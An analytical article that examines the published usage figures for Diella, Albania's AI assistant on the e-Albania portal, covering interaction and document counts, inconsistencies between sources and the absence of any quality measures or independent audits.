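| Diella, documents | "36,000 recently issued documents from the platform carried its digital seal" | Albanian Government |
| Diella, documents | "helped issue 36,600 digital documents" | NDTV |
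| Diella, services | "provided nearly 1,000 services through the platform" | NDTV |
| Diella, everything together | "about 1 million digital inquiries and documents" | Semini |

All six figures almost certainly came from AKSHI, which runs the portal and has the logs, so they are not independent measurements. Semini's million looks like the sum of the government's two figures, 972,000 and 36,000, which add up to 1,008,000. The difference between 36,000 and 36,600 documents is probably due to rounding.

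The "its" in "its digital seal" could mean Diella or the portal. Binaj, in slides on e-Albania's milestones, put the portal's output in 2022 at 6 million digitally sealed documents, or about 16,400 a day. At that rate, e-Albania would produce 36,000 in a little over two days, so the government can't have meant all the documents with the portal's seal. It must have counted a much smaller group, presumably the documents people requested through Diella.

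According to the same slides, e-Albania was already sealing millions of documents three years earlier, so it is unclear why the government called the seal a new standard. The ability to request a sealed document by voice was new.

NDTV's article described the sealed documents as ones that Diella "helped issue". This is arguably better than the official wording, since Diella probably only passed on the requests. But an AI-written summary at the top of the article dropped the word "helped" and stated that Diella "has issued" 36,600 documents. A reader who saw only the summary would think Diella had taken over a registry office's work.

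### What were the "nearly 1,000 services"?

NDTV's other number is harder to interpret. If it means completed requests, Diella completed about four a day, which is very few for an assistant with thousands of daily interactions. That reading also conflicts with the figure of 36,600 documents, since issuing a certificate is a service.

If the figure of nearly 1,000 means kinds of service, it is about right. Rama told AKSHI's staff that they had built "over 1,000 online public services", according to the Albanian Government transcript. Perhaps Diella could answer questions about nearly 1,000 of them, but then "provided" is the wrong word. Sheshi counted 19 services in November 2026, and Rama's post, quoted by Gazeta Telegraf, described them only as "easier to use". Nobody would have announced those 19 if Diella had already provided a thousand kinds of service in 2025.

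NDTV's "nearly 1,000 services" may also come from a copying error. The official count was 972 thousand interactions, and dropping the "thousand" leaves 972, which is nearly 1,000. NDTV's article gives no figure for interactions, and its "nearly 1,000 services" appears next to the document count, where the government's page gives the interactions. This is a guess, but it fits better than either of the other readings. The figure is not reliable evidence that Diella could carry out a thousand services.

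### How much use is 972,000 interactions?

The 972,000 interactions average about 4,100 a day over the 235 days from 19 January to 11 September. The government's page gives the end date only as "by September 2025". The average would be about 4,300 if the count stopped at the end of August and about 3,800 if it ran to the end of September, so the daily figure is fairly reliable if the total is right.

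The documents come to about 150 a day, or one for every 27 interactions. This ratio is much less reliable, because the voice command for documents dates from April 2025. The document count may therefore cover only 134 to 163 days, depending on when in April the feature arrived. If people used the assistant at a steady rate all year, that makes one document for every 15 to 19 interactions. The period could be even shorter, because the government wrote of "recently issued" documents. *Diella*, a profile with almost the same text, uses "newly issued", which is no clearer about the period.

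The ratio also doesn't mean that 26 out of 27 attempts failed, because many people presumably had a question and didn't want a document, and a single request may take several messages. For example, someone might greet the assistant, ask for "the family paper", say which one they mean and then confirm. AKSHI could count that as one interaction or four, and it hasn't published a definition.

This also makes it hard to compare Diella with the first chatbot. Virtual Assistant 1.0 handled more than a million questions and answers in its 385 days online, or at least 2,600 a day, so Diella seems to have been about 60% busier. But "questions/answers" and "interactions" may be different units. If AKSHI counted each question and each answer separately for the first chatbot but counted the pair as one interaction for Diella, use more than tripled. If Diella's count includes every greeting and every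 "yes", there may have been no increase. Diella's voice and costume may have attracted people, but these two numbers aren't enough to show that.

Diella's use was respectable relative to Albania's population. The 2023 census counted 2,402,113 residents, according to the statistics institute INSTAT, so there were 0.4 interactions per resident in eight months and one document for every 67 residents. Both figures slightly overstate residents' use, since Albanians abroad also use the portal.

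Comparing Diella's use with the portal's is more informative. Scan TV's *Albania exceeds expectations in digitalization*, which relays data from the Regional Cooperation Council (an intergovernmental body for south-east Europe), reports about 3.43 million users and 17 million services delivered in 2025. Even if each of the 972,000 interactions had come from a different account, at least 70% of accounts would never have used Diella. The share that did use it was surely much smaller than the remaining 30%, because people who find an assistant useful come back. If users averaged five interactions each, for example, Diella would have had about 194,000 users, or 6% of accounts.

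Seventeen million services a year is about 46,600 a day, or roughly 11 for each interaction with Diella and 300 for each document it issued. A 2025 total for sealed documents would allow a better comparison, but the nearest is Binaj's figure for 2022, which is 16,400 a day. Diella's 150 documents a day are about 1% of that, and the share stays under 2% even if all 36,000 of its documents date from the end of April or later. The true share was probably smaller, because the portal delivered almost twice as many services in 2025 as in 2022.

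Before Diella's promotion, people used it fairly often for help with e-Albania but seldom to obtain documents. Nearly everyone who obtained a certificate from the portal did so by clicking through the website, as they had before Diella was introduced.

Diella's documents also can't explain the portal's growth. Services rose by 1.8 million, from 15.2 million in 2024 to 17 million in 2025, and Diella's 36,000 documents equal only 2% of that increase. The assistant may have contributed more by directing people to forms they then filled in themselves, but the government hasn't published anything that would separate this effect from the growth already under way for years.

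### The count after the promotion

On 27 July 2026, Rama posted a video about Diella's development and gave a new total of about 3 million interactions "to date", Koha Jonë reported. 24 Orë's *Asistenti virtual i e-Albania-s me rreth 3 milionë ndërveprime* (2026) attributes the figure to AKSHI's experts, who present the project in the video. The two articles share most of their wording, so they report the same official count.

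Taken at face value, it means that Diella gained about 2 million interactions in the 319 days after the announcement, a daily rate of some 6,400, over 50% higher than before. This increase would not be surprising, since Diella had become world-famous and some people probably opened the assistant out of curiosity.

But the 3 million may include the first chatbot's million, since the government sometimes calls that chatbot Diella too and Rama's post was about the history of the whole project. If so, only about 1 million are left for the period after the promotion, or some 3,200 a day, and daily use would have fallen by more than a fifth. The official total is therefore compatible with either a boom or a decline, and AKSHI could settle the question by saying whether it includes the first chatbot.

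Neither article has an updated number of documents. That is a pity, because a document is at least something a citizen wanted and got.

### Was it any good?

These figures don't measure how many different people used Diella, how often it answered correctly, how many requests ended with the right form or document, how much time it saved people or whether they liked it.

AKSHI could easily find out most of this. Users log in before they talk to the assistant, so a simple query should count distinct users. The portal's records should show whether someone applied for a service after asking about it. Staff could measure accuracy by checking a few hundred randomly chosen conversations against the official rules. Time saved is harder to measure because people who ask for help may be slower to begin with, but AKSHI could offer the assistant to a randomly chosen half of users and compare how long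 both halves take. If AKSHI has done any of this, it hasn't published the results. Rama's July post describes communication with Diella as accurate and intuitive but gives no figures for either.

There doesn't seem to be an independent audit, user survey or academic test of Diella either. The closest studies cover the portal as a whole. One is the international audit that Rama cited in a speech published by the Albanian Government. Another is the Balkan Barometer, a regional opinion survey, which found that 89% of Albanians used online public services in 2024, the year before Diella, against 54% in the Western Balkans and 75% in the EU, according to Scan TV. That is a good result for the portal, but it measures use rather than satisfaction, and people may have had little choice once the counters closed.

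*Raport perfundimtar auditimi Performanca e ofrimit te sherbimeve online* (2025) is a performance audit of online public services by KLSH, Albania's state audit office. It dates from February 2025, when Diella was a month old, so it is very unlikely to have covered the assistant. It did examine AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. AKSHI had enlarged its staffing plan twice but was short of 40% of its staff, and some units had no employees, which the auditors thought was hurting online services. They also found that the Agency for Dialogue and Co-governance, which was meant to monitor these services, had not done so on time because the Council of Ministers adopted the necessary rules about a year late.

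That July, the Tirana think tank IDM reported in its *PAR Monitor Report Albania Service Delivery and Digitalisation 2024/2025* (2025) that AKSHI both supervises digital policy and controls daily operations. An agency in that position largely evaluates its own work, and one with so many vacancies may not find time to do so. This may be part of the reason the public has a count of interactions, which a computer produces automatically, but no error rate, which requires human checking. IDM also noted that electronic payment still didn't work properly in practice, a problem that a talking assistant can do little to fix.

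Users' complaints are also mostly about the portal. Alfapress' *500 million euros for e-government, but the system does not work* is an angry article about businesses that can't work when e-Albania fails and people who often can't get their documents. It says that Diella is the only one left to write to at weekends and on holidays, when the offices are closed, and that "even she is not solving their problems". The article must date from after the promotion, since it calls Diella a minister. It is a polemic and gives no count of cases, so it doesn't establish that the assistant generally failed. But it also complains that nobody explains to people what they need to do, which was the job AKSHI had given its assistants since the end of 2023.
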